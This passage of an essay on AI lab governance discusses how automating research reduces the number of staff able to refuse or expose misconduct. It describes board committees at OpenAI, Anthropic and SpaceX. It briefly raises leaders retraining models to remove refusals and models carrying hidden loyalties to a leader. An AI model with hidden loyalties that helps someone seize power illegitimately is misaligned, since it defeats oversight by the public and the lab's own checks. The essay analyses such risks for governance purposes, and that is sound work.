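Anthropic has published some evidence of how close this is. In September 2026 it reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. If that work needed no people at all, the lab in the example would need 444 people instead of 600, and 557 would have to refuse instead of 401. That overstates the change, because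 a supervisor can refuse to approve something. But the share grew very quickly, and a lab could decide to supervise less.

Automation may well make the remaining employees more powerful for a while. If only a dozen people know how to run the largest training system, each of them is harder to replace than a typical engineer is today. But their power also gives a leader a strong motive to choose them for their loyalty.

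An AI system that refused to falsify a safety test would also be a useful check on a lab's leaders. Developers already train models to decline some requests, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training them not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. But the lab controls the training, so a leader with enough access could remove the refusal unless other people had to approve the change. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore also want outsiders to inspect models for hidden loyalties.

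The best objection is that an employee doesn't have to be indispensable to expose a broken promise; she only has to know about it. But automation weakens this check too, because fewer people will know. If 100 employees know about a skipped test and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten employees, it falls to about 18%. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but the drop is a reason for a lab to keep embedded evaluators informed as its own staff do less of the work.

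### Can a board committee stop a launch?

The Accord relies on an independent board committee to hold managers to account. Whether the committee can do so depends largely on who appoints its members, what information they see, whether they can stop a release, and whom they report to.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | A new committee at SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
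| Who chooses the directors | The foundation | For its two current members, apparently the trust | Musk, through his votes |
| What it can see | The foundation has access to the company's models and staff | Not clear from public documents | Audit reports, under the Accord |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes, expressly | No express power that is public | The Accord gives it none |
| Whom it answers to | The foundation's board | A board with a majority of seats for the trust | A board that Musk can replace |

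OpenAI's committee has the strongest powers on paper. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore overrule Altman. As Stokel-Walker explains, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, while an internal group only makes recommendations about its safety.

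The agreement also requires OpenAI's directors to decide safety and security questions based only on the company's mission, that AI should benefit everyone, and not on what shareholders would earn. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had campaigned against the restructuring, regards this as the most important of the 20 concessions OpenAI made. The rule would stop a director from openly arguing that delaying a launch would cost shareholders too much. But a director who sincerely believes that humanity is better off if OpenAI develops advanced AI first could still vote for the launch and cite the mission.

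The committee's independence is less impressive. Delaware's attorney general required at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, met that condition from the start. OpenAI named the second, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, about six weeks before the deadline. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, which should help him learn what the managers are planning.

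Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The non-profit's board did try to impose its judgement when it dismissed Altman, which is a partial counterexample, but the attempt's failure supports Weissman's doubts. A record of the committee stopping a launch that Altman wanted would be better evidence that it works, but the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is not known to be such a case. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to judge how well a company like this is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much.

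Anthropic's committee consists of two outside directors, Novartis chief Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Both appear to hold seats that the trust fills, so the founders can't simply vote them out. But Frazier found no explicit rule that managers must defer to the board about releasing a dangerous model. The trust's power over the board also exempts Anthropic from some of the stock exchange's requirements. KSL reports that the company has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. The directors supervise both her and her brother, who is also a manager.

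SpaceX will find it hardest to create a truly independent committee. Whitehead notes that SpaceX planned to use exemptions that let it operate without an independent board. It could recruit directors who have never worked for Musk and owe him nothing, but he could remove any who voted against a launch. Zuckerberg could do the same at Meta, and so could Page and Brin at Google if they agreed.

A controlling founder could fix much of this without giving up his shares. He could sign a contract with an outside body, such as a foundation or a state. The contract would give committee members fixed terms, require their written approval for a major release, and let them publish their reasons if he removes one of them. California obtained comparable terms from OpenAI because OpenAI needed the state's clearance to restructure. No state has had similar leverage over SpaceX or Meta, so their founders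 would have to accept such terms voluntarily.
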